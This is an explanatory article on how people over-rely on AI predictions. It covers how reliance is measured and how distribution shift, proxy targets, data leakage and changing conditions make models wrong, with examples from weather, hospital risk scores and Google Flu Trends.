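# Over-reliance on AI predictions and how to teach users to judge them critically

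## What over-reliance on AI predictions means and how it is measured

Over-reliance on AI predictions means following an AI system's prediction when it is wrong and the user could have rejected it. An AI prediction is an estimate of something the user does not yet know, either a future event, such as a borrower's default or tomorrow's rain, or a present fact, such as a patient's diagnosis. Doctors, lenders, judges and shoppers act on these estimates, and a wrong one that nobody questions leads to a wrong decision. Psychologists and engineers have studied the problem for decades, first in aircraft cockpits and later in hospitals. They largely agree on which experiment to use to measure over-reliance, but disagree about which numbers to take from it.

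In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge whether used cars were reasonably priced or overpriced. Each participant judged 16 listings from a German sales site, which showed photographs, mileage, registration year and asking price alongside an AI system's verdict on the price. Three car experts had independently determined the correct answers, and the researchers picked the listings so that the AI system was correct on 75% of them.

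A car buyer who accepts a wrong AI prediction has over-relied on it if the listing gave her some way to know better, such as rust in a photograph or a mileage far too high for the price. She has not over-relied if the only defect is deep inside the engine, where she could not have detected it from the listing. Under-reliance is rejecting a right prediction, and appropriate reliance is following right predictions and rejecting wrong ones. An override is any decision to depart from the prediction, wise or not. Across many cases, a user's follow rate is the share of right predictions she follows, and her catch rate is the share of wrong predictions she rejects.

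The participants overrode the AI system in 30.5% of all trials. They rejected a correct verdict in 20.8% of trials and an incorrect one in 9.7%, so they would have been more accurate if they had always agreed with the system. Their final accuracy was between 62% and 67%, depending on what the screen showed them. More scepticism of the same kind would have lowered it further, which is a problem for the most obvious advice about over-reliance, that users should be more sceptical.

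Whether users should follow a prediction depends partly on how the system produced it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a disease-screening tool trained on data from a dengue outbreak. The base rate of a disease is how common it is in a population, before considering anything about a particular patient. Dengue's base rate was high in the outbreak data but is low in an ordinary clinic. This difference between the cases a model learned from and the cases it is now used on is called a distribution shift, and it may lead the tool to report dengue too often and overlook colds and influenza. The tool would also lose its calibration. Predictions are calibrated when their stated probabilities match how often the outcomes occur, so about 30% of the patients given a 30% chance of dengue should have it. Calibration can be judged only over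 many predictions, since one dry day does not refute a 70% chance of rain. A model may also have a proxy target, a measurable quantity that it predicts in place of the one the user cares about. For example, a car-price model trained on sellers' asking prices predicts what sellers ask, while the buyer wants to know what the car is worth.

### Trust, reliance and two kinds of error

In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023) define reliance as the behaviour of following or overriding an AI recommendation. They define trust as a subjective attitude towards the whole system that develops over time. Trust may influence reliance, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. For example, a loan officer with an hour to clear forty files may follow a system she distrusts, and an expert confident in her own judgment may overrule a system she trusts.

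Asking people how much they rely on a system is a poor substitute for watching them use it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between people's questionnaire scores for reliance and how often they followed the AI system's recommendations, so the scores account for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. In an experiment, every pilot who received a false automated alert with an instruction to shut down an engine did so. In an interview, the same pilots insisted that they would never shut down the engine in response to such an alert, and would only reduce its power to idle.

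Those pilots made an error of commission by following a wrong suggestion. An error of omission is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. In a 2001 study, pilots with a crew-alerting system detected fewer engine malfunctions than when they did the task by hand. A writer using a spell-checker can make both errors, by accepting a wrong correction or overlooking a typo the program missed. Both errors reflect automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over contrary evidence or to miss what the system did not flag. One of its causes is the wish to save effort.

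The vocabulary of over-reliance comes from research on aircraft cockpits and industrial plants such as nuclear power stations, where automation had changed operators' work from controlling systems to monitoring them. Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" (1983) examined what this change does to operators' skills. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley distinguished misuse of automation (relying on it too much) from disuse (relying on it too little), now called over-reliance and under-reliance. Medical researchers took up the subject when hospitals introduced clinical decision support, software that suggests a diagnosis or a treatment. They worried that clinicians might abandon a correct decision when the software disagreed.

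Errors of commission and omission are hard to tell apart with predictions like these. A doctor who accepts a false all-clear on a scan has both followed a wrong suggestion and missed something the system did not flag. Most current experiments show a prediction for every case and count all accepted errors together, so they provide little evidence about each type of error separately.

### The usual experiment

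Researchers borrowed the design from studies of how people take advice from one another. In a judge-advisor experiment, one person, the advisor, offers an opinion, and another, the judge, makes the final decision. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) reports that studies with an AI system as the advisor surged around 2020.

The user first records a judgement of the case without seeing the AI prediction. The user then sees the prediction and either keeps the first judgement or changes it. The experimenters know the right answer, so they can sort every case by whether the first judgement and the prediction were right and what the user did next. Using a scheme that Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023, Von Felten and colleagues distinguish four outcomes for the cases in which the first judgement and the prediction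 disagree and one of them is right.

| First judgement | AI prediction | What the user does | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Keeps the first judgement | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Switches to the prediction | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Switches to the prediction | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps the first judgement | Incorrect self-reliance |

Incorrect self-reliance means the same as under-reliance. Over-reliance has a narrower meaning in the table than usual, because it covers only users who had the right answer and gave it up.

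Researchers cannot tell whether a user relied on a prediction that matches her first judgement. Suppose the buyer decides that a price is reasonable, the AI system then gives the same verdict, and she sticks with it. The data look the same whether the verdict reassured her or she ignored it. This matters when both are wrong, because the verdict may have kept her from looking again, and the data would not show it.

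Schemmer's scheme condenses the table into two ratios. Relative self-reliance is how often users keep their first answer when it is right and the AI system is wrong. Relative AI reliance is how often they switch to the system's prediction when it is right and their first answer is wrong. A perfect user would score 1 on both. For numerical estimates, where people can move part of the way toward the advice, researchers use the weight of advice, which is the distance from the first estimate to the final one divided by the distance from the first estimate to the advice. It does not measure whether people were wise to move. A buyer who first values a car at €10,000, sees a prediction of €12,000 and settles on €11,500 has given the advice a weight of 0.75.

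Schoeffer and colleagues criticise the two-step design because many real decisions involve no independent human judgement before the prediction appears, and because people may anchor their second answer on their first. They prefer the concurrent design, in which the user sees the case and the prediction together and decides once. Mishra and colleagues used this design in their car experiment. It is more realistic, but it cannot distinguish users who changed their minds to agree with a correct prediction from those who already held the same view.

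### Follow rate, catch rate and accuracy

Even without a first judgement, a simple formula connects reliance with the quality of decisions. In a task with two options, rejecting a wrong prediction leaves only the right answer. (With three diseases to choose from this fails, because a user can reject "dengue" and still confuse influenza with a cold.) A user therefore has exactly two ways to be right, following a right prediction and rejecting a wrong one. If p is the share of predictions that are right, then

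final accuracy = p × follow rate + (1 − p) × catch rate.

Suppose an AI system is right about 80 of 100 listings. Anna follows 72 of the 80 right predictions, a follow rate of 90%, and rejects 8 of the 20 wrong ones, a catch rate of 40%. Her accuracy is 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.80. Ben has heard about over-reliance and rejects more predictions, both right and wrong. He catches 12 of the 20 errors, four more than Anna, but follows only 60 of the 80 right predictions, twelve fewer than she does. His accuracy is 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.72.

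A user who loses one percentage point of follow rate needs p / (1 − p) more points of catch rate to keep the same overall accuracy. When the system is 80% accurate, that is four points. Ben's follow rate is 15 points lower than Anna's, so he would need a catch rate 60 points higher than hers to match her, which means catching every error. If the system were right only half the time, one point of catch rate would make up for one point of follow rate, and Ben would do better than Anna, at 67.5% against 65%. How much scepticism helps depends on p, which users often do not know.

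The formula also shows that users can become more accurate without getting better at telling right predictions from wrong ones. A user who follows 70% of predictions at random has a follow rate of 70% and a catch rate of 30%. The two rates add up to 100% for anyone who cannot tell right predictions from wrong ones, so the amount by which their sum exceeds 100% is a rough measure of discernment. A user with no discernment still gains accuracy by following more often, provided the system is right more than half the time. For this reason, Schoeffer and colleagues warn against judging an explanation or a new display by accuracy alone.

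In the car experiment, participants who saw only the overall verdict had a follow rate of 67.8% and a catch rate of 43.8%. Others also saw separate verdicts from the photographs and from the technical data, with an explanation for each verdict. Their follow rate was 77.4% and their catch rate 35.4%. Accuracy was higher with the fuller display (66.9% against 61.8%), but discernment hardly differed, since the two rates sum to 112.8 with the fuller display and 111.6 without it. Mishra and colleagues conclude that the fuller display made people agree more often with both right and wrong verdicts.

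How often users agree with the system is even less informative than accuracy. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI system that is right two-thirds of the time and a user who follows it two-thirds of the time. The user is right every time if they override only wrong predictions, but just 33.3% of the time if they override only correct ones.

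### How inconsistently studies measure reliance

The field has not settled on a few of these measures. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 peer-reviewed experiments since 2018 that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour, and found three rival conceptions of it. Ten studies take what the reviewers call the traditional view and record only whether the final decision followed a right or a wrong prediction. Another ten use Schemmer's scheme and count only cases where the user initially disagreed with the AI. The remaining two take a "dominance" view and measure whether the AI's influence on the user did good or harm.

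The same act has a different name under each definition. If a user starts out wrong, sees a correct prediction and switches to it, this is appropriate reliance on the traditional view, correct AI reliance in Schemmer's scheme, and "beneficial over-reliance" on the dominance view. If a user starts out wrong, sees an equally wrong prediction and keeps their original answer, this is over-reliance on the traditional view, but Schemmer's scheme excludes it.

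These differences in definition change the reported rate of over-reliance, as Anna's figures show. She accepted 12 of the 20 wrong predictions. Suppose that in 8 of those 12 she had made the same mistake on her own, that in the other 4 she abandoned a right answer, and that she first disagreed with 24 of the right predictions. An experimenter using the traditional definition would report an over-reliance rate of 12 in 20, or 60%. One who counts only the 12 cases where the prediction was wrong and her first answer was right would report 4 in 12, or 33%. Raees and Papangelis, in their appendix, define the rate as the same 4 cases divided by all 36 initial disagreements, which gives 11%. All three rates describe the same behavior, so a reader who compares over-reliance rates across papers without checking the denominators may be comparing different measures.

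The studies vary just as much in the metrics they report. Of the 22 studies, 16 report the accuracy of final decisions, 13 some measure of over-reliance, 10 relative AI reliance and 9 relative self-reliance. Eight report how often users agreed with the system, which does not separate agreement with correct predictions from agreement with wrong ones. Only 8 measure under-reliance, so many of these studies could count Ben's extra catches without counting the correct predictions he rejected. In the car experiment, "appropriate reliance" means the correctness of the final decision, which other researchers would call accuracy.

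All of these measures are even harder to apply to chatbots. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that a conversation has no single point where the user accepts or rejects advice, and that a long answer can be partly right. The older measures still work for a risk score or a diagnosis.

The choice of participants is a bigger limitation for predictions of that kind. Twenty of the 22 studies in the review recruited lay people or crowd workers, and seven used a simulated AI system. The tasks included spotting fake hotel reviews, classifying birds and solving a maze. The reported rates come from novices with little at stake, and how well they apply to radiologists or loan officers is an open question.

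## How flawed or incomplete inputs produce wrong predictions

A model predicts by applying patterns from its training data to a new case. It gives an answer for almost any input, and an answer based on bad inputs usually looks just like one based on good inputs. Some of the clearest evidence comes from weather forecasting, where researchers can check a forecast within days and can retrain a model on altered historical data to see what it then fails to predict.

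### Cases the model has rarely or never seen

A conventional weather model computes tomorrow's weather from equations of atmospheric physics. Most AI weather models contain no such equations. Their developers train a neural network on decades of past weather to predict the state of the atmosphere six or twelve hours ahead, then feed each prediction back in to forecast further ahead. The trained network runs tens of thousands of times faster than a conventional model and is often more accurate on average.

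Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with HRES, the physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. They found the highest temperature, lowest temperature and strongest wind for each patch of land on a grid in each calendar month between 1979 and 2017, the period that supplied nearly all the AI models' training data. They then collected the moments in 2018 and 2020 that broke one of these records. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, though a single heatwave counts many times because it breaks records in many neighbouring patches.

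Over the whole of 2020, the AI models mostly did better than HRES. All three had smaller errors for wind, and GraphCast and Fuxi also had smaller errors for temperature at most lead times. But when the weather broke records, HRES beat every AI model on heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time, with the widest gap in forecasts for the next few days. The AI models forecast record heat as too cool and record cold as too warm, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models behave as if their forecasts were capped near the most extreme value in the training data.

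Testing forecasts only on days that turned out extreme can mislead, because a model that always exaggerates would do well. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison on a smaller set of cases in which the forecasts exceeded the record, and HRES still performed best. They also found that the AI models tended to fail on the same events, possibly because the models were trained on the same data. A forecaster who checks one AI model against another may therefore find that they agree even though both predictions are too low.

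If a town's record high is 38°C and tomorrow will reach 42°C, a forecast of 38°C will be 4°C too low but will still look sensible for a very hot day.

Zhang and colleagues saw that the models failed on records, but they could not change the data the models had learned from. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues changed the training data for an AI model called FourCastNet in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025). They trained some copies on the full historical data and others on data without any tropical cyclones of roughly Category 3 or above. To check whether any failures came simply from having less data, they trained further copies on an equally small dataset that kept all the strong cyclones. They then tested every copy on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

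Hurricane Lee, one of the 20, strengthened by 85 miles per hour within a day in 2023. The copies trained on strong cyclones forecast this fairly well, about a day late. Every forecast from the copies trained without them showed Lee weakening at first and then slowly recovering to a moderate Category 3 storm. When the researchers started the forecasts later, with the cyclones already stronger than any in the reduced training record, these copies forecast that the storms would weaken towards the intensities in that record. Yet they forecast the storms' paths about as well as the other copies and matched them on global accuracy, so a weather agency comparing the usual scores would have had no reason to prefer one copy over another.

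Copies of the model trained without strong cyclones from only one ocean kept some skill at forecasting them there, apparently because they had learned from storms in other oceans. AI models also seem to have learned from storms elsewhere when forecasting the rain that flooded Dubai in April 2024. An average of 60 mm fell in 12 hours over a 100-kilometre box around the city, where the maximum in the training data was 33 mm. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI models GraphCast and AIFS forecast more than 50 mm five days ahead, while Fuxi forecast less than 33 mm. Storms of the same type had brought as much rain or more to other parts of the Northern Hemisphere. The researchers found no evidence that the models had extrapolated from weaker storms near Dubai, although they did not retrain the models from scratch, which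 would have been a stricter test. A user who knows only that an event is locally unprecedented cannot tell whether the model has learned from anything like it.

Newer AI systems produce ensembles, sets of dozens of forecasts whose spread indicates how uncertain the outcome is. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, compared three of them, GenCast, FourCastNet 3 and FGN, with the European Centre's physics-based ensemble on 178 tropical cyclones. In 2025, FGN gave more probability than the physics-based ensemble to the places where the cyclone really went for about 90% of the 41 storms that the researchers could score. GenCast did so for 78%. Both still underestimated peak winds, while the physics-based ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference value. (The test covered only cyclones that did form, so it cannot show how often any of the systems forecast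 one that never came.)

The training data help explain the difference between paths and winds. The large-scale winds that steer a cyclone are common, but the violent winds near its centre are rare. The standard training data also understate their speed, partly because each grid cell is about 28 kilometres wide, so even a model that reproduced the data perfectly would forecast winds that are too weak.

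In *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (2026), Alet, Andersson and colleagues tried to correct this fault in the inputs. They trained a Google system, WeatherNext Cyclones, on the usual atmospheric data and a database of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones with their wind speeds. Its average wind speed error was lower than that of a specialised American hurricane model, and the difference was statistically significant for forecasts from half a day to just over three days ahead. The developers evaluated their own system, but forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center, some of whom are co-authors, have begun to use it. The claim that AI models in general underestimate cyclone winds is therefore out of date. Alet and colleagues think the approach could extend to extreme heat and rain, but they did not test this.

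AI models can also misjudge how often rare events occur, which the operator of a power grid might need to know. Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, trained a fast AI model on 100 years of simulated climate and used it to generate 50,000 summers. The model misjudged the frequency of heatwaves, including those that recur within decades. For France, its estimate was right for heatwaves that occur about once in 2,000 years, but only because its curve happened to cross the true one there. The 50,000 summers contained little information about extremes that was not in the original 100 years. The AI model was more useful when the researchers used its forecasts to decide which runs of a physics-based model to continue. With this method, 400 runs were enough for accurate estimates.

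### A proxy target

A model can also fail on ordinary cases if its developers trained it to predict the wrong quantity. American hospitals use risk scores to choose patients for programmes that offer extra care to people with complex needs. Places are limited, so the score should identify the patients who need the help most. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined a widely used score. It used insurance records, such as diagnoses, prescriptions and past spending, to predict how much each patient's care would cost over the next year, and this predicted cost served as a proxy for need.

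Suppose two women have the same diabetes, kidney disease and high blood pressure. One sees specialists every few months and costs her insurer $12,000 a year. The other costs $5,000 because she can't easily get time off work or reach a clinic. A model that uses predicted cost to measure need will rank the second woman as less in need of help, even if it predicts both figures exactly.

At the hospital in the study, care for Black patients cost less than care for equally ill White patients, which the researchers attributed largely to unequal access to care. Among patients with scores high enough for automatic selection, Black patients had about 26% more chronic conditions than White patients. Correcting the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients in that group from 17.7% to 46.5%. The developers could not have solved the problem by removing race from the inputs, because the algorithm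 did not use it. The risk model in the Dutch childcare benefits case, by contrast, used nationality.

People usually check a prediction by comparing it with the outcome, and by that test the model did well. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) notes that it predicted cost equally well for Black and White patients. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that the model would have passed a conventional validity check, because cost is a reliable, well-measured quantity. That is true of a check against future costs. Obermeyer and colleagues found the fault by comparing the scores with the number of chronic conditions each patient had, which is closer to a measure of need. Any hospital with the same records could have found it the same way.

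More data does not necessarily help. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) shows that an extra input can improve predictions of a proxy while making the score worse at identifying the outcome that matters. For example, if a score uses spending as a proxy for illness, a patient's distance from the nearest clinic might help predict low spending, because people who live far away go less often. The score would then rank them lower even if they were just as ill as patients who live nearby.

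Obermeyer and colleagues worked with the manufacturer on a new prediction target that combined cost with a measure of health. With this target, the excess of chronic illness among Black patients at a given score fell by 84%. Their measurements come from one algorithm at one academic medical centre, as *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026) points out, so the size of the disparity may differ elsewhere. The mechanism applies wherever access to a service affects the proxy for need.

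### Inputs that already contain the answer

Predictions can also go wrong because an input is too closely tied to the outcome. Data leakage occurs when a model's training or test data include information that would not be available when someone needs the prediction. For example, a model that predicts pneumonia from records listing the pneumonia treatment will score very well in testing, but it will be useless for diagnosing patients who have not yet been treated. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) compiles reports of leakage from 17 fields, affecting 294 papers.

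A subtler version of the problem arose with a sepsis model that Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, provided to hundreds of hospitals. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat early. The model repeatedly calculated a risk score from data in each patient's record, including vital signs and laboratory results, but also evidence of what staff were already doing, such as orders for antibiotics.

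In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. They measured its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63. At the alarm threshold they studied, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alarms were right. An alarm is most useful for a sepsis patient who has not received antibiotics promptly, and the model flagged only 183 such patients, 7% of the 2,552 with sepsis.

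A later Michigan study shows that such a model can seem more accurate than it is when its scores reflect what staff already suspect. Suppose a nurse notices that a patient is confused and feverish. A doctor orders a blood culture and starts antibiotics, the score rises in response, and a day later the patient is confirmed to have sepsis. An evaluation of the whole stay would count this as a successful prediction, even though the doctor suspected sepsis before the score rose. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, recalculated the model's performance at different points in the stay. The model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time using scores from the entire stay, but 62% using only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. Using only scores from before anyone had ordered a blood culture, its performance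 was close to chance.

The antibiotic order is already in the record when the model calculates the score, so using it is not leakage in the strictest sense. A doctor's suspicion is also good evidence of sepsis. But the score is meant to warn doctors who do not yet suspect anything, and in those cases the model has no antibiotic order to use. A doctor watching the score cannot easily tell whether it reflects her own order, so a high score that follows the order looks like independent confirmation.

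Epic revised the model in 2022. STAT, a health news outlet, reported that the company made the model less dependent on antibiotic orders, changed its definition of when sepsis begins and advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients before using it. The Michigan figures are for the earlier version, so they are weak evidence of how well the current one works.

Some model inputs reflect medical attention less obviously than an antibiotic order does. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* (2022) describes a stroke model whose significant predictors included colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury. These predictors identify people who use a lot of health care but have no bearing on stroke risk, so a model that depends on them may do worse for people who rarely see a doctor.

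### A changed world

Even a model with a sensible target and clean inputs can go wrong when the relationship between the two changes. Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008, estimated how many visits to American doctors were for flu-like illness. *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data* (Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2009) describes how the researchers tested 50 million search terms against past figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and kept 45 whose popularity rose and fell with the flu. The system could produce an estimate within about a day, while the CDC's own reports took one to two weeks. Its estimates followed the official figures very closely in weeks that the researchers had held back for testing.

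Google Flu Trends underestimated the first wave of the swine flu pandemic in spring 2009, and Google revised the system. In *The Parable of Google Flu*, Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014) found that it later overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. At one point in the winter of 2012–13, its estimate was about double the CDC's.

Lazer and colleagues gave two explanations. One was that the developers had searched 50 million terms for matches to only 1,152 data points, so some terms matched by coincidence or because they were seasonal. The developers had already discarded terms about high-school basketball, whose season coincides with flu. The other explanation was that Google had kept changing its search engine. It began suggesting related health terms and showing possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms, which may have led healthy people to search for flu. The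 system counted a search by someone worried by the news the same way as a search by someone with a fever.

A user could have found this fault without knowing anything about search engines, because the CDC published its figures a week or two later and the estimates were too high week after week. Projecting the CDC's slightly old figures forward would have been more accurate than Google Flu Trends, and combining the two would have been better still. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015. *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO* (Yang, Santillana and Kou, 2015) describes a method that adds recent official figures to the search data and re-estimates the weight of each term every week. The search data were still useful when regularly checked against the outcome. Markets can change in the same way, and Zillow Offers, the home-buying business that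 closed in 2021, depended on price forecasts in a market that changed.

Google Flu Trends suffered a distribution shift in which the meaning of the inputs changed. Predictions can also go wrong when the inputs mean the same thing and only the base rate differs. Suppose a test detects 80% of people who have a disease (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of those who do not (its specificity). A hospital where 20% of patients have the disease tests 1,000 people, and so does a clinic where 2% have it.

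| Per 1,000 patients | Hospital, 20% have the disease | Clinic, 2% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 200 | 20 |
| Correct alarms | 160 | 16 |
| False alarms | 80 | 98 |
| Missed cases | 40 | 4 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 67% | 14% |
| Share of all results that are right | 88% | 90% |

The clinic has more healthy people to raise false alarms about and fewer sick people to find. With base rate b, sensitivity s and specificity c, the general formula is

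share of alarms that are right = s × b / (s × b + (1 − c) × (1 − b)).

The same calculation is easier with odds. A sick person is eight times as likely as a healthy one to set off the alarm (80% against 10%), so an alarm multiplies the odds of disease by eight. In the hospital, the odds go from 1:4 to 2:1, or 67%. In the clinic, they go from 1:49 to 8:49, or 14%. The alarm is identical in both places, but a doctor who knows her local base rate can do this calculation in her head.

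If the test reported a probability of 67% with every alarm, that figure would be calibrated in the hospital but almost five times the true probability in the clinic. The dengue tool that learned from an outbreak would make the same error. Overall accuracy does not reveal this error. It rises slightly, from 88% to 90%, because the clinic has more healthy people, who are easy to classify correctly. The clinic still should not ignore the alarms, because dismissing all 114 would be correct 98 times but would leave 16 sick people untreated.

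The example assumes that sensitivity and specificity are the same in both places, but they often differ. Patients in a clinic tend to have milder or earlier disease than those in a hospital, so a test may miss a larger share of them.

### Missing or outdated facts about the case

A model may be accurate across a population but lack the one fact that decides a particular case. For example, a model that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within a month may have her age, diagnoses and blood results, but not the fact that her husband, who managed her medicines, died last week. The prediction may not hold for her, even if it is right for the average patient with her record.

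Software rarely stops when a fact is missing. Developers commonly fill the gap with an average or typical value, or let the model treat the blank as information. In medical records, a missing entry often ends up meaning "no". If a patient had a heart attack before moving from another region and her new hospital has no record of it, the model may treat her the same as a patient who has never had one, and give a single figure with the same number of decimal places for both.

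Weather models have the same kind of problem, because every forecast starts from an imperfect estimate of the atmosphere's present state. *Robustness Test for AI Forecasting of Hurricane Florence Using FourCastNetv2* (2025) notes that few studies have examined how imperfect starting data affects AI forecasts of a hurricane's path. It quotes a definition of robustness as the ability to handle such inputs gracefully and produce a stable prediction. Forecasters want that stability when errors in the starting data are small, but when the errors are large it removes a warning sign, because a wildly implausible forecast would prompt someone to check the inputs.

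Language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn from text collected up to a certain date and lack later information unless they can access newer sources. Asked whether a borrower can afford a mortgage, a model without such access may use last year's interest rate and give a fluent, well-reasoned answer in which only the rate is wrong. Users cannot fully rely on the developer's stated cut-off date either. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) found that a model's knowledge of a particular source often ended before that date, partly because newer web collections contain many old copies of pages.

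Since then, developers have connected most chatbots to web search, which removes much of the problem when the chatbot searches and finds the right page. It can still answer without searching, or find an article that has since become outdated. AI forecasts of elections and wars, whose accuracy a later section covers, depend heavily on web search. A chatbot user has an advantage over someone with a risk score, because she can check the dates of any sources the chatbot lists.

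### How averages hide failure in a subgroup

Most of these faults affect some cases much more than others, but developers usually publish figures averaged over all cases. Suppose 95% of the patients in the test data belong to one group and 5% to another, and a diagnostic system is right for 95% of the first group and 55% of the second. Its overall accuracy is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.55 = 0.93. Raising accuracy in the smaller group to 95% would raise the overall figure by only two percentage points.

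Tropical cyclones are an even smaller group, covering about 0.5% of the points on a global weather grid, according to a figure Chalumeau and colleagues cite. Doubling the average error at those points alone would therefore raise the global average by only about half a percent. This is why Sun and colleagues could remove every strong cyclone from the training data with little effect on global scores. Scoring the regions around cyclones separately helps, but that score is still an average over many places and several variables. Chalumeau and colleagues found that GenCast scored better than FourCastNet 3 in those regions yet underestimated peak winds by more at short and medium lead times.

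Calibration has the same weakness. If a score gives each of 1,000 patients a 30% risk of a complication and 300 of them have one, it is perfectly calibrated for these patients as a whole. But 800 of them might belong to group A, in which 200 have the complication, and 200 to group B, in which 100 do. The real risk is then 25% in group A and 50% in group B. If a doctor treats mainly patients from group B, the score will consistently understate their risk.

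Checking each group separately would expose the error, but only if someone thinks of the right group and has recorded who belongs to it. Results from small groups are also imprecise. If 40 patients each have a stated risk of 30%, the expected number of complications is 12, but chance alone could easily produce anything from 7 to 17. A hospital that counted 16, a rate of 40%, could not tell whether the score underestimated these patients' risk or they had been unlucky.

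## Why people accept wrong predictions

People usually catch a wrong prediction only if they check it. Researchers have offered several reasons why people don't check. Checking takes effort, and time may be short. People may stick with the first answer they see, or trust the system because it has been right so far or sounds certain. They may also feel that the system shares the responsibility. Few experiments have isolated any one of these causes by varying it while holding the others constant, and some of the best-known results fit several explanations.

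### The effort of checking

Checking costs time now and pays off only if the prediction is wrong and the check reveals it. Let p be the share of predictions that are right, d the chance that a check exposes a wrong one, L the loss from acting on a wrong one and c the cost of the check. Checking is then worthwhile when

(1 − p) × d × L > c.

Suppose a system is right 95% of the time and a ten-minute check exposes half of its errors. A user will catch an average of one error in every 40 checks, which take 400 minutes. That time is well spent if the error is a missed cancer, but not if it is a small overcharge on a used book. If the system improves to 99%, catching each error takes more than 33 hours. This calculation also leaves out the risk that a check leads the user to reject a correct prediction. People who check less as a system gets better may therefore be acting sensibly, and someone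 who follows a wrong prediction has not necessarily been careless. *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* reports that reviews of clinical software identify the work of verification, complex tasks and mental load as main influences on over-reliance.

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,372 participants in total. The experiments used puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer, which people could check in seconds. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people first think it costs 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

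In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, 121 people solved seven puzzles on their own and 238 could consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong one on others, at random, each time with a short rationale. Participants consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny rather than handing over part of a task while continuing to think about it. Across all three experiments, participants who consulted the chatbot followed 73.2% of its wrong answers.

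These percentages overstate the harm, because many participants would have given the tempting answer even without the chatbot. People without it solved 45.8% of the puzzles. On the puzzles where the chatbot was wrong, people with access to it solved 31.5%, about 14 percentage points fewer. The 31.5% includes puzzles on which they never opened the chatbot. If they did as well on those as people working alone, accuracy fell by about 27 points on the puzzles where they consulted it.

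When the chatbot was right, accuracy rose to 71.0%. The average across the two conditions is about 51%, roughly five points higher than with no chatbot, even though the chatbot was wrong half the time. Surrendering to the chatbot did not reduce overall accuracy in this experiment, but it did reduce accuracy on the puzzles the chatbot got wrong.

If people skip checks because the effort isn't worth it, a reward should make them check more. In the third experiment, 238 of 450 participants earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had solved it. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, while the control group rejected 20.0%. They also followed slightly more of its right answers (92.2% against 87.6%), so they were better than the control group at telling right answers from wrong ones.

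Participants who received payment and feedback still followed more than half of the wrong answers. Shaw and Nave always combined the two, so they could not tell whether people thought harder because of the money or because the feedback had shown them that the chatbot made mistakes. Participants also used the chatbot in only one session and on one kind of puzzle, which psychologists designed to have an attractive wrong answer. Many real predictions don't involve an attractive wrong answer, but they take longer than a few seconds to check.

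### Saying "I don't know"

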